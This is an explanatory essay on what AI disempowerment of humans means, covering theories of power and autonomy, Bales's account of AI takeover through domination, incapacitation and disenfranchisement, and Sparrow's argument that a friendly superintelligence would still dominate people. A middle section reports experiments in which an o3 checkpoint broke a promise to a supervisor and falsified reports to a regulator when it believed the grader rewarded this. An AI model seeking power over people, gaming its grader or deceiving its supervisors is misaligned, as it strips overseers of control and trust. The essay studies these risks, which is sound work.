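# What it means for AI to disempower humans: concepts of agency, value and empowerment

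## What power, agency, autonomy and empowerment mean

Human disempowerment, in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), means a loss of people's power, either to AI systems or to a world that such systems largely run. The term covers cases as different as machines seizing control of armies and governments, and people keeping their rights and comforts while their decisions matter less each year. Some researchers also apply it to a single conversation that leaves a chatbot's user believing something false. What people would lose in each case depends on the meaning of power and of three related ideas, agency, autonomy and empowerment, which philosophers and development economists developed without AI in mind.

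Three statements from November 2026 show the range of meanings. The first comes from a series of public lectures that Paul Christiano gave in Toronto. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) introduces him as head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems with goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He said that many people might die, and that even if they did not, a takeover would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

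About ten days later, Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described something narrower, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

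Sovereignty, control and involvement differ. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target that a program proposes is involved in the decision, but it is doubtful that she controls it. An AI system that obeys one general would satisfy Xi's wording, because it is under human control, but everyone else may still be at its mercy. Christiano's comparison needs care too, because most people do not call the shots on Earth today. A farmer in Malawi already cannot stop the US military. If a takeover would deprive the farmer of something, it must be either a share in a power that humans hold together, though philosophers dispute whether humanity is the sort of thing that can hold power, or some more modest power that the farmer has now.

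### Power-to, power-over and power-with

The broadest notion is power-to, the capacity to do or bring about a range of things. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin noted that the word "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". She described power as "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal" (quoted in *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). Peter Morriss, another theorist of power-to, stressed that a capacity exists whether or not anyone uses it. A woman with a car and a licence has the power to visit her sister in the next town, including on days when she stays at home. If the car breaks down overnight, she loses some power, even if she had no plans to go anywhere.

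Power-over is a relation between agents. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B "would not otherwise do". A manager who can move a waiter from the lunch shift to the night shift has power over the waiter. Because the definition depends on what B would have done anyway, ordering the waiter to do what he was already about to do doesn't demonstrate power over him.

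People can be under someone's power without being disempowered. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and to further their skills and careers. Bales therefore counts only illegitimate power over others as disempowerment, and calls it domination. Philip Pettit's influential theory of freedom implies that such power wrongs people even when its holder never uses it.

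In *Rethinking Power* (1998), Allen argues that feminist writers had treated power only as domination or only as empowerment. Her own account includes power-with, the ability to act with others for shared ends. Tenants who each write to the landlord about a broken lift may get no answer, but they may get a new lift if they withhold the rent together. Before Allen, Hannah Arendt held that power exists only while people act together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the contrast between power-over and power-with to Mary Parker Follett. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* (Zheng, 2022) develops the idea politically, describing this kind of solidarity as the ability of otherwise powerless people to organise themselves and change society.

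Theorists disagree about how power-to and power-over are related. Some, including Allen, treat power-over, the capacity to impose one's will, as a kind of power-to. Pitkin thought the two were simply different meanings of one word. For practical purposes, it matters more that people can gain power-to while someone else gains power over them. A medical AI that anyone can consult lets millions of people do more about their own health. If one company owns it and can cut anyone off, that company also gains power over those millions, so whether the AI empowers people has no single answer.

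People can also lose power without anyone taking it. Iris Marion Young, who criticised the view that power is something some people hold and others lack, argued that power is widely dispersed in modern industrial societies but domination persists because institutions and habits constrain people even without a tyrant at the centre. Sally Haslanger similarly distinguishes oppression by a person who does wrong from oppression that lies in a society's arrangements. A warning about AI may therefore be sound even if it doesn't identify a machine that wants power or a human who is seizing it, but whoever gives the warning has to explain how the arrangements cause harm.

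### Power over what people want

Dahl's definition takes people's wants as given. Steven Lukes, a political sociologist, argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that it therefore misses the most effective form of power, which is shaping what people want. Suppose a factory owner wants no union. He can dismiss the workers who join one, and Dahl's definition covers this because he wins an open conflict. He can also keep the subject off the agenda of every meeting, a form of power that Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had described in 1962. Or he can use the company newspaper, the school he pays for and his choice of whom to promote to persuade his employees, over twenty years, that unions are for the disloyal. He then no longer needs to dismiss anyone, and an observer looking for conflict will find none.

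Bales notes that AI systems could have this sort of power, since a system that shapes human preferences and beliefs can steer a civilisation indirectly while people still make the decisions. Humans would still sign the laws and cast the votes, so measuring power by who fills those roles would show no change.

It is hard to show that someone has such power. Lukes originally defined power as affecting someone "in a manner contrary to" their interests. The factory's employees say they do not want a union, so anyone who claims that the owner has power over them has to hold that their interests differ from what they say they want. That may well be true, and one can look for evidence, for instance by asking workers elsewhere who never read the company newspaper what they want. But such a claim lets an outsider overrule what people say about their own lives. The same difficulty arises with autonomy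 and adaptive preferences.

### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes it as a profile of capacities rather than giving a single test for it. A system may represent its surroundings, have goals, attach expected values to possible actions, choose among them, plan ahead, learn from surprises, and do all this more or less free of outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees. A sponge larva has no proper nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, so it has a little agency, unlike a grain of sand drifting in the same current. An organised group of agents can also be an agent itself.

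Human agency depends heavily on circumstances. Ward (2024), in *Theorizing Non-Ideal Agency*, notes that laws, tools, customs and relationships make it possible to name a child, repair a bicycle or sue a landlord. However determined people are, they can't sue a landlord in a country without courts. Ward concludes that, since agency comes in degrees, it is more accurate to say which kind of action a change makes harder, and for whom, and misleading to speak of "giving" agency or "taking it away". People's agency can therefore shrink because the institutions around them have changed, even if they themselves have not.

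Autonomy is self-government, or acting on aims that are one's own. Engineers call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous if it works without supervision, and the last item in Chai and Railton's profile is autonomy of this kind. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli describes a person's autonomy as the capacity to act on reasons "one can genuinely call one's own". A recruit to a cult may raise money for it energetically and cunningly, which shows plenty of agency, but one can still doubt her autonomy. A political prisoner, by contrast, may have firm convictions that he reached for himself and almost no means of acting on them. Philosophers use a related word, authenticity, for the relation between a particular judgement or action and the values a person really holds.

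In the early 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave the best-known account of what makes an aim someone's own. Their account is hierarchical, because people have desires about their desires. People are autonomous when the desires that move them are ones they endorse on reflection. Frankfurt's example is a drug addict who craves the drug and wishes that he did not. When he gives in to the craving, he acts on a desire he rejects, and so he does not govern himself. Another addict, who is glad of the craving, has no such division. Dworkin added that manipulation or deception must not have produced the endorsement, because whoever can implant a desire can presumably implant approval of it as well. Critics objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If the lower one needs endorsement before it counts as the person's own, it is not obvious why the higher one does not. There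 is also some reason to distrust reflection itself. Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in which participants picked the most attractive of several faces and the experimenters then handed them a face they had not picked. Most participants did not notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed.

The relational reply is that people learn to have aims from parents, friends and languages they did not choose. Feminist writers after Carol Gilligan, and political theorists such as Michael Sandel, objected that the self in traditional theories seems to exist before and apart from its ties to others, and to inspect its desires alone. A patient whose memory is failing may be able to say what she wants only with the help of a daughter who knows her well, and that help makes her more self-governing. Cavalli accordingly treats autonomy as a process on a scale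 between complete determination and self-determination, which moves up and down with a person's surroundings. On a relational view, relying on an AI system is no more a loss of autonomy in itself than relying on a daughter. Whether autonomy is lost depends on what the reliance does to the person, and whether she can still question the helper and turn it down. A wife who has grown up to believe that wives must obey, and who endorses that belief on reflection, passes Frankfurt's test, but many relational theorists would say that she is less than autonomous because of how she has had to live.

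### Empowerment in development theory

Economists and sociologists who study poverty have had to make these ideas measurable. In his 1984 lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew the central distinction between two perspectives on a person, well-being and agency, neither of which "can subsume the other". Well-being is how well someone's own life goes. Agency, for Sen, covers all the goals a person has reason to pursue, including goals that do her no good. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* adds a second distinction of Sen's, between achieving something and being free to achieve it. Both distinctions apply to a doctor who leaves a comfortable practice for a hospital in a war zone. She was free to live well but chose otherwise, so her well-being falls. If her patients recover, she has achieved her goal as an agent. Someone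 who forces her onto the plane home will improve her well-being but override her agency.

So a population can become healthier and richer while its members have less and less say. The social economist Naila Kabeer has made this point about women in poor countries. According to BroadAgenda, a University of Canberra publication, she argues that better living standards and welfare are good but need not challenge anyone's power, and that a paid job is at most one route to empowerment.

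*Resources, Agency, Achievements* (Kabeer 1999) defines empowerment as the process by which people who lacked the ability to make strategic life choices acquire it. Strategic choices are those that set the course of a life, such as how to earn a living and whom to marry. The ability has three dimensions. Resources are the preconditions, and include claims on other people as well as money and land. Agency is the process of deciding and acting, which includes bargaining and quiet evasion as well as open decisions. Achievements are the outcomes. A woman who inherits a field has a resource, but she gains little agency from it if her brothers decide what to plant and keep the proceeds. If she runs the farm and her daughters stay in school as a result, that is an achievement brought about by her own decisions. Kabeer holds that no single dimension is enough to measure empowerment, because researchers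 can't tell from land titles who makes the decisions, or from school enrolment whether mothers had a say in it.

Two consequences of this account matter for AI. First, a failure to achieve something counts as disempowerment only if it comes from a constraint on the ability to choose, since people also fail through laziness or because they wanted something else. Second, empowerment is a change, which *Gender equality and women's empowerment* (Kabeer, 2005) defines as a move out of a condition in which people "have been denied" choice. A billionaire who always had choices is therefore powerful without being empowered. Warnings about AI mostly describe the reverse change, in which people lose choices they had. They also often concern collective decisions, which are only loosely like the example of the farmer's field.

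### Adaptive preferences

Kabeer's measures are hard to apply when people do not want the choices they lack. Such people may have adaptive preferences, which are preferences that have narrowed to fit the few options a person has. The philosopher Jon Elster's model was the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A girl in a village where only boys go on to secondary school might want to be an engineer at nine, but say sincerely at fifteen that school is not for her. A satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem. If a school for girls opened and she then wanted to attend, that would be good evidence that her earlier preference had adapted to her options, though not conclusive evidence, because new options also change people's minds in ordinary ways.

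Preferences of this kind make it hard to judge a loss of power by asking the people affected. If the fox had lost the grapes gradually and learned to dislike them at the same pace, it would report no loss.

The opposite mistake is to stress the limits oppression puts on people so heavily that they no longer count as agents. A theorist who stresses their agency, though, may overlook what oppression has done to them. Ward discusses this problem, which the philosopher Serene Khader calls the agency dilemma. Uma Narayan accused some Western feminists of seeing women elsewhere as "dupes of patriarchy" or its prisoners, when many of them were bargaining. A woman who keeps to a dress code she dislikes because it lets her travel to work in peace has made a shrewd bargain, though on bad terms. She would take a better option if she had one, so her preference has not adapted. People who hand tasks to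 machines also differ in their reasons. Some have lost the wish to do things for themselves, while others never cared about the task and are glad of the free time. Their behaviour looks the same from outside, so a claim that AI has reshaped what people want needs evidence of how their preferences formed.

### Four questions about any loss of power

AI could take power from one person, a class of workers, a country's citizens or the human species, and whether humans have been disempowered can depend on which of these is meant. "Humans" could be said to remain in charge even if only five people held power. Bales remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control to AI differs from the loss of democratic control, and that many people might well gain from the dictator's loss.

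We also need to specify what someone has the power to do. The abilities to feed a family, refuse an employer's order, vote out a government and switch off a machine are separate powers, and a person can lose one and keep the rest. Bales uses this distinction to sort the possible losses from an AI takeover into three kinds. Lukes's point adds a power that people seldom list, the power to form one's wants without someone else arranging them.

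A loss of power is measured against a baseline. The baseline may be the past, as when citizens have less say than their parents had. It may be the course events would otherwise have taken, which is how Bales frames humanity's influence over civilisation. Or it may be what people are entitled to, whether or not they ever had it. The choice of baseline can change whether someone counts as having lost power. Someone who gains a free and excellent AI doctor has more power than she had last year, but may have less than if her town had kept its clinic. When elections end, a person who never had a vote loses nothing compared with the past, but by the standard of entitlement she has been wronged all along.

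Why the loss of power matters depends on what kind of value power has. Something has instrumental value if it is good for what it brings about, and final value if it is good for its own sake. Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the present means to some future good, which makes its value instrumental, while Arendt regarded power as an end in itself. Readers can test their own view by imagining that AI systems took over every important decision and made each one at least as well as people would have, so that health, wealth and safety were the same or better. Anyone who thinks people would still have lost something of worth gives human power final value. Someone who sees no loss must base the case against disempowerment on a prediction that AI systems would in fact decide worse, or would decide for someone else's benefit, and evidence about how the systems behave could overturn that prediction.

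## When AI takes power: three ways humans could lose it

Warnings about AI takeover claim both that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and that humans will lose theirs as a result. Writers on the subject have argued at length for the first claim but mostly taken the second for granted. Bales examines the second. For the sake of argument, Bales assumes that AI systems will seek power, get it, and have goals that include no respect for human flourishing, and then asks what people would lose. Bales guesses, however, that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

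### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Domination is illegitimate power over someone. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but one plausible sign is that its holder can use it against the interests of the people under it. Powerful AI systems would probably dominate people in this sense even if they never interfered with anyone, so the paper concentrates on active domination, in which they do interfere. Suppose an AI system gains control of the world's payment networks. It makes every adult spend ten minutes each morning labelling images and freezes the account of anyone who refuses. People otherwise live as they please, and their governments still decide about schools, wars and space travel. This is active domination with hardly any other loss, although people who can't end the arrangement have lost a little of their say over how the world goes.

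Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build flourishing lives, including their power to get food and shelter, form friendships and find meaningful things to do. It can happen without anyone giving orders. For example, thousands of automated trading agents, each with a modest target, could buy up grain, fertiliser and water rights. Parliaments might ban the trade after four years, so humans would still steer civilisation, but until then hundreds of millions of families would be unable to feed themselves properly. Bales compares such an accumulation of small demands to a plague of locusts.

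Disenfranchisement happens when humanity loses the influence it would otherwise have had over the shape of civilisation. If AI systems settled the rest of the Milky Way and left Earth to humans, people might live well and take orders from nobody, but almost everything civilisation did would happen without them. The definition concerns humans as a group, so a dictator who ruled the world through obedient AI would dominate everyone else without disenfranchising humanity, because a human would still be making the decisions. Disenfranchisement could be a huge loss for the species even if the farmer in Malawi barely noticed it.

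Disenfranchisement and extinction are separate, though each makes the other more likely. If humans died out, they would normally lose all influence, except perhaps through a plan they had left for AI systems to carry out. People who care whether humanity survives make many important decisions today, and disenfranchisement would remove that protection.

### An argument that uses "power" in two senses

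There is a quick way to get from AI's gain to humanity's loss:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore humans will lose power.

The argument has a small gap, because those who lose power might be animals, though humans would probably lose power too if AI systems gained it everywhere. The serious fault is that "power" means one thing in the first line and another in the second.

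The first line is true of domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. Bales calls this a "dual nature" and avoids the more familiar term "zero-sum", which would imply that the gain and the loss can be measured on a single scale and cancel out. The first line is false of power-to, since a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients who recover may also be able to do much more. It is also false of some kinds of power-over. In Amy Allen's example, a basketball coach has power over the players without disempowering them.

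The second line depends on a claim about power-to, which writers on AI call the instrumental convergence thesis. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to sell shoes have different goals, but both would do better with more money, more computers and fewer interruptions. So if capable systems choose their actions to promote some goal, many of them will seek the same means, whatever the goal is. Joe Carlsmith, whose definition Bales adopts, accordingly takes power to be whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives", which is a definition of power-to.

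When the two senses are separated, the argument is that illegitimate power over others always disempowers them, and AI systems will become able to do many things, so humans will lose power. The conclusion doesn't follow. To repair the argument, one must show either that AI systems will also gain illegitimate power over people, or that their growing power-to will make people lose power in another way. Bales develops both repairs.

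### The first repair: power over people

An AI system that seeks only power-to, the ability to get things done, could still have two reasons to seek power over people. Human labour may be useful to it, for instance if it can design a power station but cannot pour concrete. Free humans are also a danger to it, because they may switch it off or build a rival.

Whether that would be domination depends on the standard of legitimacy. Suppose an AI system grows rich and hires a million people at good wages to build data centres. On one view that Bales draws from Allen, power over people is domination unless its holder exercises it for their benefit. The system hires people for its own ends, so it dominates them. On a looser view, there is no domination if the workers in fact benefit. Bales prefers the stricter view and would weigh the workers' gains against the harm of domination. The stricter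 view is demanding, since most human employers also hire for profit. Anyone who holds the looser view and still expects domination must also assume that AI systems would get more from people by force than by paying them.

That premise is doubtful. States have sometimes used war to take what other people produce, but they have often traded for it instead, because even the winner of a war suffers losses. If an AI system attacked, people would try to shut it down with the help of the AI systems they still controlled. If several systems competed for power, humans might ally with some against the others. Trade can also make peace more attractive by giving both sides something to lose. Bales cites economists who found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many partners can raise it, because peace with any one partner then matters less. Having several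 AI systems could therefore help people by giving them possible allies, or harm them by giving each system other trading partners, so that peace with humans matters less to it.

Trade might still leave people under AI control. If one AI system were a town's only employer and only lender, the town would find it hard to refuse the system's terms. Critics have made similar complaints about US-backed international lenders and China's Belt and Road projects. But showing that unequal trade disempowers people takes a longer argument than showing that conquest does.

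The first repair also needs AI systems of roughly the right strength. A weak system can't take control of people. A very strong one may have no reason to, because it does every job better than human workers would and people pose no threat to it. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone. If AI improves gradually, it will pass through this zone. But perhaps no such zone exists, because any system able to overpower humanity would already be strong enough not to need humans. Or the zone may be short, so that AI systems control people for, say, a decade and then no longer have a reason to.

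Uneven abilities would widen the zone. A system that can break into any bank but cannot repair a power line has the means to control people and still needs electricians. AI systems too strong for the zone are not very reassuring either, because a system that has no use for people has one less reason to avoid harming them.

### Broadly scoped goals

Even active domination need not ruin anyone's life. Paid work can make people's lives better. A system might also be able to protect itself just by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now. Whether people would lose more than this depends largely on the scope of the systems' goals.

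A broadly scoped goal applies over long periods and at large scales. Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system. Its goal could be narrow, such as advising within the next minute on whether to make one particular trade, or broad, such as making as much money as possible, with no limits on when or how. A system with the narrow goal is finished after a minute, but one with the broad goal can always make more money, so it has a reason to get a little more work out of people and to suppress even minor interference. Control over people could therefore turn into incapacitation. It could also turn into disenfranchisement, because a system that can use the resources of a whole civilisation has a reason to decide what that civilisation does.

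The scope of a goal also includes how much certainty of success it requires. A system that would take over a government to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent does not have a narrow goal in this sense, even if its task is small.

Narrow goals make the larger losses less likely but do not rule them out. If seizing control were easy enough, many systems with modest aims might agree by contract to seize it together and then serve every member's aim. They might also cause such losses without planning to, like the agents that bought up the grain.

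### The second repair: taking resources

The other repaired argument does not require AI systems to control anybody:

1. AI systems will increase their power-to by acquiring resources such as land, energy, money and factories.
2. Some of these resources will be ones that humans have or need.
3. If the systems' goals are broad enough, they will keep acquiring resources for as long as any are left.
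4. Therefore people will lose what they need to build good lives and to shape a civilisation.

The second step can fail, because a better way of mining may leave everyone with more metal. But stealing a resource is sometimes easier than producing it, and easily reached deposits will run out. At the extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, warned that "you are made out of atoms" which an AI could use for something else. Bales finds this chilling but adds that nobody has established that AI systems will have such insatiable goals.

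AI systems could harm people by using power as well as by acquiring it. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz observed that anyone who changes the physical world generally changes the conditions in which other people live. A landowner who dams a river can stop villagers downstream from fishing without giving them any orders. AI systems might similarly make the planet less habitable without aiming to. The Goldilocks zone is irrelevant here, since people who are useless and harmless to a system may still live on land that it can use.

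Bales ends with ten premises about AI systems and the world around them. They do not all have to be true for humans to lose power, and they support different losses:

| Premise | Active domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems have goals that favour seeking power and that humans fail to steer | Supports | Supports | Supports |
| AI systems are more capable and more numerous than humans, who hand them much power | Supports | Supports | Supports |
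| AI systems pass through the Goldilocks zone | Supports | Only if the loss comes through control of people | Only if the loss comes through control of people |
| Force works better than peaceful cooperation | Supports | Only if the loss comes through control of people | Only if the loss comes through control of people |
| Some goals are broadly scoped | Not needed | Supports strongly | Supports strongly |
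| AI systems gain power-to at others' expense | Little direct support | Supports | Supports, but not needed if AI takes only what humans never had |

The premise about broad scope matters most for the worst outcomes, and in 2024 Bales called it an open empirical question. Researchers have since begun to measure how training affects AI models' goals.

### Evidence from reward-seeking

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (often a program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers want a model that tries to do the task well, but the model may learn to aim for a high score instead, which researchers call reward-seeking. The difference is hard to see because a model that aims to write good code and one that aims for high scores behave alike as long as good code scores highly.

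Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job.

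The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader favoured finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader favoured honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap between the two conditions also widened over training in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

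Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions of the model had simply become more obedient to everyone. They used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks, and each test put two of four sources in conflict: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. During training, the model followed the grader increasingly often, while its choices between the other sources changed little. The increase was clear on some kinds of task and uncertain on others. It may also depend on the model, because vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

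These results support the premise that humans may fail to steer AI systems' goals, at least when they train for capability alone. Reinforcement learning made this model's honesty depend more on how it was graded, though the developers didn't set out to do this. The results also give some support to the premise that AI systems will be goal-driven, since the late version behaved differently when its beliefs about reward changed, as a system pursuing a goal would.

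They do not show whether such goals are broad. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval as a means, for instance to avoid modification now and gain influence later. The first may want only a good mark on its current task, which is a very narrow goal. The second may have an aim as broad as any that Bales considers. Both would break the promise. An experiment to tell them apart would have to make a model choose between a good mark now and something larger or later.

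There is some reason to expect the narrow kind. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that training scores depended only on fairly immediate results, so a typical reward-seeker would not care what happens years later. Developers could satisfy it with few resources, and one copy would readily report another copy's misconduct for a better score. This makes a broad alliance of AI systems less likely.

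The essay, which its author presents as speculation, also describes two ways such a system could still disempower people. Its goals might change while it is in use, perhaps because someone gives it an extremely ambitious task, and one copy might pass its new goals to others through a shared memory. Or a very capable system might take over because that is the most reliable way to secure its mark. The mark is trivial, but the system insists on near-certainty of getting it, so its goal is not narrow by Bales's definition. Researchers therefore need to know both what goals a system has and how much it would do to remove a tiny risk of not achieving them.

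Other work examines why training would favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An AI that practises on only a few kinds of task can score well with a separate habit for each. Working out what the grader rewards is useful on every kind, so with enough variety this strategy can come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests the framework on several training set-ups.

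Measurements of this kind might eventually show whether training favours broadly scoped goals. But a strategy that works on many tasks is different from a goal that extends over centuries. A student who finds out before every course what the exam will cover uses the same strategy in every subject, but may only want to pass. Reward-seeking also may not appear at all. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motives that training might produce, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

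### The galaxy case

If AI systems with very broad goals do appear, they might still leave people alone. Bales describes a case in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing civilisation there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-scale civilisation. The systems might leave Earth to humans because they had some minimal concern for human flourishing, or because humans had terrible weapons that could survive a first attack, so that taking Earth was not worth the risk.

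Humans in this story are largely disenfranchised, but whether they are disempowered is a question that Bales deliberately leaves somewhat open.

The difficulty is that "disempowerment" describes a loss of power and also suggests that something has gone wrong. Philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate thick concepts, and cruelty is a standard example. A mother whose grown son moves abroad loses most of her influence over his life, but few people would say that he has disempowered her. Anyone who did would be implying that she ought to have kept that influence. In the galaxy case, two people could agree about who controls every star and still disagree about whether humans are disempowered, because only one of them thinks the arrangement is bad. Bales holds that the word becomes more reasonable the more undesirable the arrangement is, so we have to judge the arrangement before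 we can decide whether to use the word.

One could try to avoid this by defining disempowerment in purely descriptive terms, as having less influence than one would otherwise have had. Humans in the galaxy case would then be disempowered if they could have settled the stars themselves, even though they would have lost nothing compared with the past, since humans have never governed another star system. But calling them disempowered would no longer imply that anything was wrong, and anyone who objected to the arrangement would have to explain separately why humans should run more than one planet.

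Bales identifies three things that affect that judgement. The first is when people make it, since those deciding whether to build such systems may reasonably refuse a future that would be hard to condemn once the systems existed. The second is what the systems do with the galaxy, which they might fill with worthwhile lives or with nothing of value. The third is how much morality demands. If a flourishing Earth is enough, humans lose little of importance when AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. If morality requires as much good as the available resources allow, and the AI systems produce none, almost all the good humans could have done is lost, even if everyone on Earth lives well.

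## Life under a benevolent superintelligence

An AI system might also stay on Earth, gain complete power over people and treat them well. Suppose such a system cures most diseases, keeps the peace and otherwise leaves people alone. A retired teacher decides to sail across the Atlantic in a small boat. The system could lock the harbour, disable her engine or send her false weather forecasts, but it does none of these things, and she sails. Some philosophers think she has lost her freedom anyway. Bales sets such cases aside to focus on active domination, in which AI systems do interfere.

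### Freedom as non-domination

Their argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Pettit (2026), a leading figure in its revival, traces it in *Domination and Subordination* to the Latin word *dominatio*, which named a slave's dependence on a master's will. A slave remained a slave however much his master allowed, because he could act only as long as the master was willing. Pettit therefore holds that freedom is the absence of domination. On a more familiar view, freedom is the absence of interference, so the teacher is free to sail if nobody stops her.

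*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's 1997 definition of domination to AI. Under this definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make.

The capacity to interfere counts even if its holder never uses it. Pettit's example is an employer who can sack people for talking about politics but lets them say what they like at election time. In his terms, the employees have latitude but not liberty, since they speak with the employer's permission. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, threatening to do either, and misleading someone about it. Giving a false weather forecast can therefore be interference, as can locking a harbour.

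Power is "arbitrary" in this sense if its holders can use it at will, without having to respect the interests and opinions of the people it affects, even if they use it predictably and reasonably. Republicans can therefore accept laws. A tax office interferes with everyone, but it need not dominate taxpayers if they can appeal to a court and vote out the government that sets the rates. Pettit requires that people be able to "more or less effectively contest" a decision that doesn't answer to their interests or ideas. As Simpson notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", which makes it clearer that good judgement by the powerful is not enough.

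The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and choosing one's friends. They are important for living well in a given society, and everyone can exercise them at the same time. Nobody can be completely protected in these choices, so Pettit offers a rough standard, the eyeball test. People have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The test depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, not on whether they feel it. A slave brave enough to stare at her master still lacks enough protection, because his power over her gives her good reason to fear him.

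So people can be dominated without knowing it. If the teacher learned ten years later that the system had been able to stop every boat on the ocean, she would realize that she had been less free than she thought. The dominating agent, however, has to know about its power, because it cannot use that power at will if it is unaware of it. Oddly, this means that an AI system able to override everyone would not yet dominate anyone if it did not know it could override them.

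### Why a friendly AI would still be a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow thinks the problem with being a pet is that a dog may have the run of the house, but only for as long as its owner likes. Many people who worry about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every kind of thinking) have concluded that the main task is to make it friendly, which Sparrow thinks misses this problem.

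Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, in answer to the objection that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary because it would interfere only in people's interests. Suppose the system stops the teacher from sailing because it expects a storm. It may be right, and she may later be glad she stayed. But she could not have made it let her go, and acting in someone's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they can resist.

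Sparrow argues that people might not be free under a superintelligence even if it asked them what they want and carried out their decisions, as a civil service does. He sees some merit in this arrangement, because people can use AI as a tool for their own goals. But he holds that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to reasons and justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop it when it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might be impossible to overthrow, even if it always listened to people's reasons.

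This answer assumes that a superintelligence could outwit any human attempt to limit its power, an assumption Sparrow takes from other writers on the subject. If people kept a reliable way to overrule or replace the system, consultation would look much more like ordinary government. Sparrow's argument therefore doesn't apply to AI that people can remove, however clever or helpful that AI may be.

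The last proposal is to build an AI that is certain never to turn against people. Sparrow says that even this is not enough, because the machine could still harm people if it wanted to. People would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He is unsure that such a machine would count as an agent, and doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way. Making its motives permanent would also make its idea of what is good for people permanent, and that idea might be wrong.

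Sparrow expects life under such a system to fail the eyeball test. People would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs please those who feed them, and would find it harder to make plans while wondering how it might react. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should ask whether to do AI research at all. He allows that people might have reason to become AI's pets in some circumstances, but only if the benefits were spectacular.

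### God, aliens and parents

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains why so much depends on this. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because the likely outcome is a safe arrival. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking followed by their release some days later, they could refuse to board without asking about the odds. Sparrow's argument, if it works, makes a friendly superintelligence that sort of best case. Luck sets it out in four steps:

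1. Freedom is something people should want.
2. If so, they should also want to live without being dominated.
3. If they should want to live without being dominated, they should hope that nobody ever builds a friendly superintelligence.
4. Therefore they should hope that nobody ever builds one.

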